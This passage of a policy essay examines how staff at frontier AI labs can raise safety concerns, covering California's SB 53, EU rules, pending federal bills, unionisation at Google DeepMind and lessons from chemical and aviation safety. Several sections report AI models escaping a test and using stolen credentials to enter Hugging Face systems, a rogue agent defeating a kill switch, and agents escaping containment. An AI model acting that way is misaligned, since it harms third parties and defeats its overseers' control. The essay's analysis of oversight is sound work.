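The Commission also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to promoting a healthy risk culture. Examples include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, staff using internal reporting channels, managers acting on the reports, annual reminders of the company's whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against people who inform the authorities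 about systemic risks. The surveys are a good idea, since the survey after Texas City revealed far more about BP's refineries than the company's hotline had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

It is unclear how much these rules help employees in California. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report, but the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and those laws may not stop an American employer from dismissing her for it.

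### Bills before Congress

Federal law could remove many of the differences between states. The main proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsors the House version, H.R. 3460. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as covering current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. They would need only a reasonable belief, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. It would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into arbitration.

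All three people in the virus example could therefore warn the federal government under this bill. But the bill would only protect them from retaliation and would not require the company to set up a channel, investigate or reply, so it would complement SB 53's process rather than replace it.

The bill has strong bipartisan support but has moved slowly. Grassley tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the House version went to the Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025 and has not had a markup, the session where a committee amends and votes on a bill. The American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), a larger package that includes support for AI whistleblowers, has not had one either.

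In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the idea its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as must-pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still arguing over additions to the bill at the start of December, particularly on chip exports to China. The whistleblower amendment had not become law by then.

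Two other proposals could affect the state laws:

- **The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).** Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced it after a draft called the Great American AI Act, which had its own whistleblower protections. According to Broadband Breakfast, the original text would stop states from adding their own requirements for AI developers on incident reports, outside audits and openness about risks. In November Trahan proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws. The bill's new text had not appeared by late that month, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte.
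- **Anthropic's draft bill.** Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft that the company has shared with members of Congress. It would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers, publish safety plans and undergo regular review by outside evaluators. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

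As summarised in these sources, neither proposal lists state whistleblower law among the subjects it would override. But either could still weaken SB 53's protection indirectly, because much of the law's value to ordinary employees comes from making it a violation of state law to break a safety framework. If Congress removed California's duty to follow a framework and put nothing similar in its place, the billing engineer would have no violation to report. A federal law with its own framework duty would avoid this, because section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations.

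Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and any new version would need new committee work. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the chances of AI whistleblower protection may not change much because both parties have sponsored it.

### What the companies offer

Before SB 53, each AI lab decided how its staff could raise safety concerns, and the labs differed most in how a report reached the board.

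OpenAI told Computer Weekly in 2024 that employees could use an anonymous integrity hotline, speak to their managers, attend leaders' office hours or put questions to the board. The company published its policy on raising concerns in October that year. Its 2025 safety framework lets any employee report a breach of the framework under that policy.

Anthropic's 2024 safety policy gave staff a more specific route, letting them anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. The officer had to update the board regularly on substantial cases, and complaints about the officer's own conduct could go to board members. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, which was the open letter's first request. However, the officer worked for the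 company, and the policy set no deadline for a reply.

Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company are listed on the stock market. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's audit committee to have a procedure for confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting. It does not require one for complaints about dangerous products, so employees would have to raise concerns about a model through the company's general compliance channels. British whistleblower law also protects DeepMind's staff in London if they report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. xAI's 2025 risk framework mentioned whistleblower protections for employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but it did not describe an internal process.

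SB 53 has made these differences less important for companies that meet its definition of a large developer. Each must now let covered employees report anonymously, give them monthly updates, and report to its directors every quarter. Company policies still matter for everyone else, such as contractors, engineers outside the safety teams, and people with less serious concerns. For example, OpenAI's hotline could accept a concern about an overworked testing team, even though SB 53 does not require the company to investigate it.

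The companies do not have to publish how many reports they receive or how they resolve them. The Air Charter Safety Foundation publishes this information for its aviation programme every year without identifying anyone. An AI lab with several thousand staff could do the same, and employees might trust the channel more if they could see that others used it.

### Which forms of involvement the rules supply

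The table shows which of the five forms of worker involvement each law or policy provides, and includes the PSM standard for comparison. Protection from retaliation has its own column.

| Law or policy | Access to information | Consultation | Seat on the team | Channel for reports | Stop-work authority | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | Yes, for covered employees | No | Yes |
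| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | No | Only under general state law |
| Illinois's 2026 law | No | No | No | Yes, for covered employees | No | Yes |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | No | On the channel itself, where national law provides | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU code of practice | No | Staff surveys suggested | No | Yes | No | Yes, for signatories |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
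| Company policies | At the company's discretion | Informal | At the company's discretion | Usually | No general right | Promised by some |
| US PSM standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Under a separate law |

An AI lab in California must give its employees a channel for raising hazards, but it can decide how to test a model, and whether to release it, without consulting them. The PSM standard requires chemical plants to consult their workers and show them hazard analyses, but gives workers no channel for raising a hazard on their own initiative.

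The gap is probably smaller in practice than in the table, because the people who test models for dangerous capabilities are employees and already see the results. But the company could at any time move a sceptical researcher to another project or restrict her access to test results, and SB 53 would help her only if she could show that this was retaliation for a protected report. A plant operator who lost access to a hazard analysis would not have to prove his employer's motive, because the PSM standard gives him the right to see it.

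Channels also work better when people know enough to use them. Staff can read the safety frameworks and risk assessment summaries that developers publish, but a summary may omit the result that would have worried them. The billing engineer in the example could report the virus model only because she happened to see a shared document.

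## Who could speak for the staff of an AI lab?

The chemical and aviation rules rely heavily on workers' representatives. A union official can read a refinery's hazard analysis, and a union usually has a seat on the committee that reviews airline employees' reports. AI labs have almost no such representatives. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reported that when staff at Google DeepMind's London office asked for a union in May 2026, the company confirmed that neither DeepMind nor Google UK recognised one. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) cites US statistics showing that 3.7 percent of workers in computing and mathematical jobs are in unions, compared with 10 percent in other industries. She attributes this partly to good pay and stock options.

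### Letters, a resignation and anonymous sources

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's production systems. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too fast, according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished.

On July 28, employees of those companies and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees did not ask any company to slow down yet. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster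 than anyone can understand or control.

Senior executives also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Outsiders can't learn much about where staff and managers disagree from a statement that managers helped write.

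The list of signatories that the GitHub user akrolsmir copied on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 1,134 entries. Of these, 267, or nearly a quarter, were anonymous, even though some of the industry's most senior people had signed the statement. Some anonymous signatories may only have wanted to avoid journalists, but others may have doubted that their employer's support would last.

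On September 8, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He said incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion had added to his worries. Other researchers then spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Six people told The New York Times that workers were urging top executives to pause development.

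Within days, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Executives had been discussing the idea since at least July, so it is hard to say how much difference Coxon made. A drawback of resigning is that he will not see the test results of Anthropic's next model.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is meant for staff who stay in their jobs. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned and encouraged staff to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The group wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. It is a voluntary network, so no company has a duty to consult it or answer its letters.

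In November, more than two dozen sources told Axios reporter Madison Mills about a wider dispute. Many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some insiders thought researchers could work out how to control the models, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones entirely. Researchers and employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

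OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe. It also said that it might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither reply addressed how staff could take part in such decisions.

The report's two dozen sources are anonymous, chose to speak, and make up a small fraction of the two companies' thousands of employees, so it can't show what share of staff agree with them. A staff survey like the one at BP's refineries would show whether these fears are common. An elected representative would have a stronger claim than a journalist's source to speak for colleagues, and could do so without leaking anything.

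### The union case at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind's London office are trying to get that kind of representation through a union. Their campaign began after February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models for classified work. More than 600 employees signed an open letter opposing the deal, according to Fortune (2026).

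In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98 percent to seek recognition for both the CWU and Unite. Only people who had already joined the CWU could vote, so the result doesn't show what most of the office's staff wanted. Google pointed out that staff as a whole had not voted to unionise.

The demands in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* centre on military work:

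- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military;
- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent ethics oversight body;
- a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds.

An oversight body could also examine whether a model is safe to release, but the campaign is not mainly about accidents or loss of control. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's existential risk than about defence contracts.

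The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) reports an employee's claim that managers had ignored petitions with hundreds of signatures and had answered questions at staff meetings with "non-answers". If that is accurate, DeepMind's staff could speak up but could not make anyone reply properly.

Google rejected the request for recognition in May and offered talks through Acas, a public conciliation service. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, the unions applied on November 12 to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a British employer to recognise a union. A CWU official said managers had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise. The company said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

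Bot Mutiny reports that the case concerns roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200. The committee has to agree which employees form a sensible group for bargaining, so the number could still change. According to *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, at least 10 percent of the group must already belong to the union, which would mean 100 to 120 people here.

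Press reports had given no ballot date by early December, but staff expected a vote in the coming months. Pooran's *GTA developer Rockstar's UK staff vote against union recognition deal* reports that 75.3 percent of voters at the games company rejected recognition, on a turnout of 93.2 percent, in a ballot that opened on the day of the DeepMind application. Rockstar's dispute had nothing to do with military contracts, so the result may be a poor guide to how DeepMind staff would vote, but it shows that organisers can misjudge their colleagues' support.

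### What recognition would give them

DeepMind argues that staff could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, and not over which contracts the company takes. The law largely supports this argument, because an order from the committee requires bargaining on pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to cover more. The unions' campaign for all of Google UK asks for bargaining on those three subjects, according to Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*.

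An employer can voluntarily agree to more, and Lewis Silkin lists the allocation of work among the subjects that a collective agreement may cover. A right to refuse military projects would fit there, as would a rule against taking a safety researcher off a model because she criticised it. But staff would probably need to threaten a strike to get DeepMind to accept such a clause. Some have already discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving the Gemini chatbot.

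Recognition would also give the union a right to be consulted on health and safety if it asked, which could matter more for this purpose than bargaining over pay. However, British safety representatives deal mainly with dangers at the workplace, such as eye strain and long hours. The risk that a model helps a stranger grow a virus would be harder to bring within their role.

The publicity has already had some effect. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who supported the union, resigned in October over the company's military contracts and published her employment agreement, which included a lifelong ban on negative comments about DeepMind. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend such clauses for existing staff. That change would help anyone who might want to warn about a model.

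Other unions may follow. On October 30 a new law gave British unions a right to enter workplaces to recruit. Google agreed three days later to admit the union Prospect, according to The Next Web's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026). Prospect wants a say in how the company introduces AI. Google said the deal built on its work with "internal employee representative groups", so it already accepts that some employees can speak for others. How much those groups could do about a dangerous model would depend on who chooses their members and what managers let them discuss.

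### What US law protects

Most staff of the leading AI labs work in the United States, where the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs unions in private companies. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* explains that section 7 of the Act protects workers who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. Two evaluators who jointly complain that they have three days to do two weeks of testing would very probably be protected, because they are complaining about their workload.

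Suppose a lab's evaluators complain only that a model could help someone make a weapon. The harm would fall on the public, and the evaluators' own pay, hours and conditions would stay the same. In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), the Supreme Court protected workers who distributed a newsletter about the minimum wage and a state law on unions, because political issues can affect people's interests as employees. But the Court accepted that the connection to those interests can be too weak for the workers to be protected. The connection would probably be too weak for a warning about a weapon, although a whistleblower law such as California's might protect the evaluators.

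Staff who are worried about a model's release can often tie their concern to their own jobs, for example by asking for more people on the safety team or a written promise against reprisals. This framing is legally sensible, but it could distort their message, because a manager could settle the complaint by hiring two more testers and still release the model.

The method of protest matters too. Google fired 28 employees in 2024 after sit-ins over its cloud contract with Israel, saying they had disrupted its offices. The workers' group says about 50 were eventually fired. The workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, but no outcome has become public, so it is still unclear whether the Act would protect a similar protest at an AI lab.

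The Act also excludes many of the people who know most, including independent contractors and supervisors, who have authority to use their own judgement in matters such as hiring, assigning or disciplining others. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers, who make company policy or use their own discretion in carrying it out. In 1980 it applied this exclusion to professors at Yeshiva University because they largely ran the university's academic affairs. A researcher who leads a team, or who helps to decide whether a model meets the company's release standard, could fall into one of these groups. Researchers with more influence over safety decisions are therefore likely to have less protection if they join their colleagues in criticising those decisions.

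### Why a company can't simply set up a committee

A lab that tries to avoid these problems by creating its own staff safety committee risks breaking US law. In the 1930s many employers set up "company unions" that they controlled to keep independent unions out, so Congress banned employers from dominating or financially supporting a labour organisation. The definition of a labour organisation is broad enough to include any committee in which employees take part and which exists, at least partly, to deal with the employer about grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work.

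After workers at Electromation, an Indiana maker of electrical parts, objected to changes in pay and attendance rules, the company set up "action committees" on subjects such as absenteeism, smoking and pay. Management chose the topics, limited the size of each committee and paid members for their time. In 1992 the Labor Board ruled that the committees were labour organisations that the company dominated in violation of the ban, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1994. The Board reached a similar decision in 1993 about safety committees at a DuPont chemical plant in New Jersey, where workers already had a union. Congress passed a bill to relax the ban in 1996, but President Clinton vetoed it.

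The Board looks for a pattern in which employees make proposals and management accepts or rejects them, which is close to what the chemical rules mean by consultation. In a 2001 case about a can factory, the Board allowed committees that could make decisions themselves, because they were doing management's work rather than making proposals to it. A staff committee with real power to delay a model's release might therefore be less likely to be found unlawful than one that could only advise.

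Whether the ban applies also depends on what the committee discusses. A committee that discussed only whether a model could help terrorists might fall outside the ban, because that is arguably not a condition of work. It would have to avoid discussing its members' workload, the size of the safety team and the treatment of people who raise concerns, which are some of the most useful topics it could take up. The usual remedy for a breach is an order to disband the committee, so a lab would risk embarrassment more than a large fine. The ban does not cover an independent group such as the Coalition as long as companies neither run it nor pay for it.

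### Scott Alexander's case for organising

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI staff should organise without trying to become an official union, mostly because of their bargaining power. Unlike cashiers, frontier AI researchers are hard to replace because very few people can do the work. If a dozen top researchers threaten to leave, the company will want to negotiate whatever the law says. He says two employees with a name for their group would be enough to start, and they could call it a research council if "union" sounded too hostile.

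He suggests that such groups could hold companies to their promises, such as letting in outside evaluators by a fixed date. They could also demand figures on how much computing power goes to safety, and resist unfair dismissals. He cites OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October over an alleged leak, and says the accusations now seem to be false. He argues that even staff who trust their leaders might want such a group, because outsiders would find a company's promises easier to believe if someone inside could object when it broke them.

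For staff who would rather blow the whistle or resign, Alexander recommends getting advice from Psst, a nonprofit that offers legal help to tech workers. He warns that a company can easily identify a whistleblower who complained internally first. This is a problem for any system that encourages people to raise concerns internally before going outside. Staff representatives might reduce it, because a representative could raise a concern on behalf of several people, making it harder to tell who it came from.

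His boldest idea is for staff at rival labs to cooperate. For example, OpenAI might want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor because Anthropic might build one first. If staff at both companies refused to work on such a model, neither company would have to fear the other. According to the New York Times article, the companies worry that agreeing to slow down together could violate antitrust law, but unions have some exemption from that law.

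The exemption has limits, and Alexander concedes that his example may be only borderline legal. In Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3 (1945), the Supreme Court held that a union loses its exemption if it joins with businesses to control a market. Two staff groups that made the same demand independently of their managers would be in a better legal position than two that acted with their chief executives' tacit approval. But the companies' leaders have publicly supported slowing down, so a court might find it hard to tell whether the groups had acted independently. Alexander would welcome a borderline case anyway, since he expects the courts to move more slowly than AI. A borderline case may suit a campaign, but it is a poor basis for a permanent safety channel.

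### Would staff speak for the public?

Staff disagree about the risks, so it is hard for one body to speak for them. The sources in Mills disagreed about whether to train new models at all, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did not want a pause. Liguori thinks that worrying about "rogue" models distracts from choices that leaders are making now, and says her colleagues are also divided on military work. A group that demanded a halt to training could lose most of its members. A staff body could probably find more agreement on narrower questions, such as whether testers had enough time. Hazard analysis teams in chemical plants work mostly on similarly narrow questions.

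Many employees also hold shares in the company. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to list on the stock market in September, and Anthropic had done so by late November. A researcher who delays a profitable model may reduce her own wealth, possibly by a lot. Some employees with shares still speak up, as the calls for a pause show, and a disaster would also hurt the share price. But a researcher who gains from each release is badly placed to judge a small chance of a very large harm, and so are the executives she would be trying to restrain.

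The third objection seems the most serious. Unions exist to help their members, and a staff group might trade public safety for something its members want more. Alexander suggests starting with the risk that AI will automate researchers' jobs, because the issue would attract colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe. That could work well for recruitment, but a company might then offer job guarantees in return for dropping the demand for outside evaluators, and many members would accept.

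Chemical workers face less of a conflict because a release usually reaches the operator before the town, so a safer plant protects both. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the engineer who built it is in no more danger than anyone else. Some people at AI labs clearly have public-spirited motives, since Coxon and Liguori gave up their jobs, but a rule can't depend on every representative having them. Representatives would be more useful for revealing problems than for deciding how much risk the public should bear.

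Alexander's argument may also hold only for a short time. He warns that AI could start making researchers obsolete as early as next year, and they would lose their bargaining power along with their jobs. A legal right would last longer, so staff have a reason to press for one while they are still hard to replace.

### Elected representatives without a union

Workers can have safety representatives without a union. On British offshore platforms the whole workforce, including contractors, elects them. Rockstar's staff could reject a union and still elect colleagues to handle safety, because those are different questions. Representatives who dealt only with safety would also find it harder to trade a safety demand for higher pay.

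Since 1996, British employers have generally had to consult non-union staff about health and safety, but they can choose whether to do so directly or through elected representatives. DeepMind already has this duty. Washington State, where several AI companies have offices, requires a safety committee at any workplace with more than ten employees on a shift, and employees must elect at least as many of its members as management chooses. But both laws concern dangers to workers, so neither obliges an employer to discuss what a model might do to the public.

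The table compares the possible speakers.

| Who speaks | Who chooses them | What they can raise | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary group, such as the Coalition | People who decide to join | Anything | Nothing, though US law limits retaliation over working conditions |
| Recognised union in Britain | A union with enough support among staff | Pay, hours and holidays, plus workplace safety | Bargain and consult |
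| Company-run committee | Management | Whatever management allows | Nothing, and US law may forbid the committee |
| Elected offshore safety representatives in Britain | The whole workforce | Major hazards and accidents | Consult them and show them the safety case |

An elected representative at an AI lab would lack a union's lawyers and strike fund, and might have to challenge a vice-president alone. Offshore representatives have the same weakness, but they can call a government inspector. A representative of AI staff would need someone similar to call, and permission to show them the test results.

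In the United States, elections alone would not remove the legal risk. If a lab wrote the committee's rules, set its agenda and could abolish it at will, the Labor Board might still find that the lab dominated it. A law that created the representatives and protected them from removal by the company would make that finding less likely, especially if it also specified how they fit with the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Voluntary committees would still carry the risk, so even a lab that wanted elected staff to question its decisions would have reason to ask its lawyers first.

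## Could these duties be carried over to AI labs?

The chemical, aviation and AI rules each give workers some, but not all, of the five forms of involvement, as the table shows. SB 53 is California's law on frontier AI, and the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) is the voluntary American scheme in which a committee reviews employees' reports.

| Form of involvement | PSM standard (US chemical plants) | Seveso III (EU chemical sites) | Aviation reporting rules | SB 53 (California AI developers) |
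|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Hazard analyses and all other information the standard requires | Nothing specific | Companies must explain their safety actions to staff | Nothing beyond what the developer publishes |
| Consultation | On hazard analyses and the design of the safety programme | On internal emergency plans at upper-tier sites, plus unspecified involvement in the SMS | In Europe, on the company's just culture rules | None |
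| Seat on the team | One employee with experience of the process on each hazard analysis | None | A staff representative on ASAP committees | None |
| Channel for reports | None | Near-miss procedures, without protection for the reporter | Confidential system, with protection from reprisal | Anonymous process for covered employees |
| Stop-work authority | Emergency shutdown by qualified operators | None | None | None |

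SB 53 provides only a reporting channel, and the PSM standard provides much of what it leaves out, such as employee access to hazard analyses. Combining the two would be a reasonable starting point for a lab, because researchers need to see a risk assessment before they can report flaws in it.

### What each form would mean

Access to information would let staff read the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and the records of past incidents. Labs already write much of this down. Under the text passed by the California Legislature, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The company can black out trade secrets in the documents it publishes, but it must keep the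 blacked-out information for five years. A participation duty could let the staff who work on a model read the full documents and check the published summaries against them. The extra cost would be small.

Incident records matter as much as test results. Chemical plants must review an incident report with everyone whose job is relevant to the incident. If AI labs had the same duty, the engineers who build test environments would read the full report on any agent that escaped from its test environment.

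Labs would need a set point at which to consult workers. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review their risk assessments when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It does not mention the decision to start or restart a training run. The PSM standard (eCFR) does require a check at the comparable stage in a chemical plant. The employer must do a "pre-startup safety review" before hazardous chemicals enter a new unit. The review confirms that a team has analysed the hazards, that the employer has resolved the team's recommendations and that every operator has completed training.

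A lab could hold a similar review before a large training run. Staff could say little about the model's abilities, because nobody knows them for certain until training is under way, but they could comment on containment, monitoring and which results should make the lab stop. A second consultation before release would cover the abilities the model turned out to have.

The team should include someone who has done the work. For a release decision, that probably means an evaluator who tested that model. One worker may not be enough, since what a hazard team found at Chevron's Richmond refinery depended on who was on it. A lab's review would also need a security engineer, and a biologist if the tests concern viruses.

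The confidential system could be modelled on ASAP. A manager, a staff representative and an outsider would receive the reports, recommend a response and tell the reporter what happened. The company could refuse a recommendation but would have to explain why in writing. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a weaker arrangement at OpenAI, whose whistleblower channels run through the legal team, which would also respond on the company's behalf. The outsider is the hardest member to find, because the United States has no AI inspectorate to send one. An outside evaluator might serve instead. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it was finalising contracts with third-party safety assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

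Stop-work authority would let someone pause a training run or withdraw a model from use. A training run is easier to stop than a refinery unit because copies of the model are saved regularly and training can resume from the latest one. A pause would still cost the largest labs a great deal of money, mostly through idle chips and a later launch. Under EPA's 2024 rule for chemical plants, workers who know the process may recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge may carry it out. Similarly, an evaluator at a lab could recommend a pause, the engineer on shift could order it, and the reporting committee could decide when to restart.

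The authority to shut down an AI system is of little use if the switch doesn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions a recent incident in which an AI "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Chemical plants must inspect and test their emergency shutdown systems and record the results, and a lab could do the same with its kill switches.

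### A skipped security review

An invented case shows how differently the four sets of rules would treat the same warning. Suppose a lab pauses a training run because an agent inside it has reached the open internet. The lab has promised in its published safety framework that the security team will check containment before any paused run resumes. On Monday an engineer who maintains the computers finds that the run restarted on Friday night without the check. Her manager says the security team will get to it next week.

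The chemical and aviation rules don't cover AI training. Applying them means treating the training run like a refinery unit or aircraft that went back into service without a required inspection.

Under the PSM standard, the engineer could probably prove her case but might never get an answer. The standard requires written procedures for starting up after an emergency shutdown, and a pre-startup review if the plant has modified the unit significantly. She has a right to read the records, which would confirm the omission. But the standard does not require her to tell anyone in particular, or require anyone to reply. If the restart could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release, the employer must start an investigation within 48 hours. A manager could argue that it couldn't have, since nothing leaked, and the omission might then go unexamined until the next compliance audit, up to three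 years away. If nobody acts, she can complain to OSHA, which can issue a citation.

Seveso III requires the operator to have a procedure for reporting near misses, particularly those in which a protective measure failed, so she would tell the person that procedure names. The directive sets no deadline for a reply. She could then complain to the national authority, which must investigate serious complaints as soon as possible, and her safety representative could appeal to it under the EU's general law on workplace safety. If the authority found the precautions seriously deficient, it would have to ban the use of the unit. If it did nothing, her remedies would depend on national law.

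An American airline would have to accept her report in confidence, but the FAA's rule sets no deadline and does not require the airline to reply to her. If the airline had an ASAP that covered her, an FAA inspector would see the report and the committee would tell her how it had resolved the matter. The airline would also have to record its reasons for refusing any recommendation.

Europe has the clearest timetable. If the missed inspection was on the list of occurrences that staff must report, the employee would have 72 hours to tell the company, which would have another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the company's analysis found a safety risk, preliminary results would generally be due within 30 days of the employee's report and final results within three months. The authority would already know about the event if the company missed those deadlines.

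SB 53 is the only one of the four laws that would apply. It requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, and the lab's framework promised the check, so the restart broke the law. The engineer doesn't have to argue that anybody could have died. If the promise had appeared only in an internal policy, she would have to show a danger of catastrophic harm. The lab could also remove the promise later, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

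A lab worker who maintains computers may use the anonymous process only if she is a covered employee, which is doubtful. If she qualifies, the lab must update her every month and share her report with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If her report concerns a training run, the run could be over before she gets the first update. If she doesn't qualify, she can report the violation to a government agency, and California's general whistleblower law would protect her.

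The lab might never tell the state about the skipped check, because it is not a critical safety incident, which by definition requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the lab ignores the engineer, only the attorney general can seek the penalty for breaking the framework, which is at most $1 million. SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to decide or reply.

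None of these rules would require anyone to pause the run while the question was open. The aircraft would probably stop flying, but only because separate airworthiness rules require the inspection. A narrow stop-work right could have the same effect at a lab by letting staff pause a run whenever a check the lab has promised is missing. The engineer would only have to point to the empty record, without judging how dangerous the run was, which she may be badly placed to do. The run could resume as soon as somebody did the check.

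### Robinson's case and other proposals

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft the company's preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In October 2026 he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He thought it had worked for chatbots, but not for agents that act in the world.

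David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, wants frontier labs to "run like nuclear power plants or busy airports", as quoted in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gave the example of a mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box before a flight. He said airports have enough fail-safes to keep one such mistake from causing a disaster, but AI labs do not. He thought government could help by making that kind of redundancy an expectation.

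This is a case for more layers of protection, and worker participation can add one by letting colleagues read a risk assessment and object to it. But a lab could satisfy Robinson with automatic checks and outside experts while giving its ordinary staff no say.

In his essay, he also expressed doubt about legal duties in general, arguing that the industry needed to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. The differences among BP's five refineries support him to some extent. But a rule can still help where the culture is bad, because workers at those refineries kept the right to read the hazard analysis, whatever their managers thought of them.

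Robinson's own worries show where the nuclear comparison weakens. Labs are training AI that is good at breaking out of its containers, and he asked what would happen if it became better at escaping than people are at keeping it in. A faulty reactor valve does not look for a way around the operators. Layers of protection work best when they fail for unrelated reasons, and a capable agent might defeat all of them with the same skill. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson therefore asked for companies to rely more on the safety expertise of other fields, and for new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking. Older industries can teach labs how to run a review but cannot supply that science.

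OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training when it needs to. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the case for an industry slowdown. Tom's Hardware reports that he called the concerns of Anthropic's chief executive a "distraction" and pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies already face for rogue agents. He was not discussing staff channels, but his argument would make them look unnecessary too. But liability usually comes after the harm, and it depends on evidence that often only employees have.

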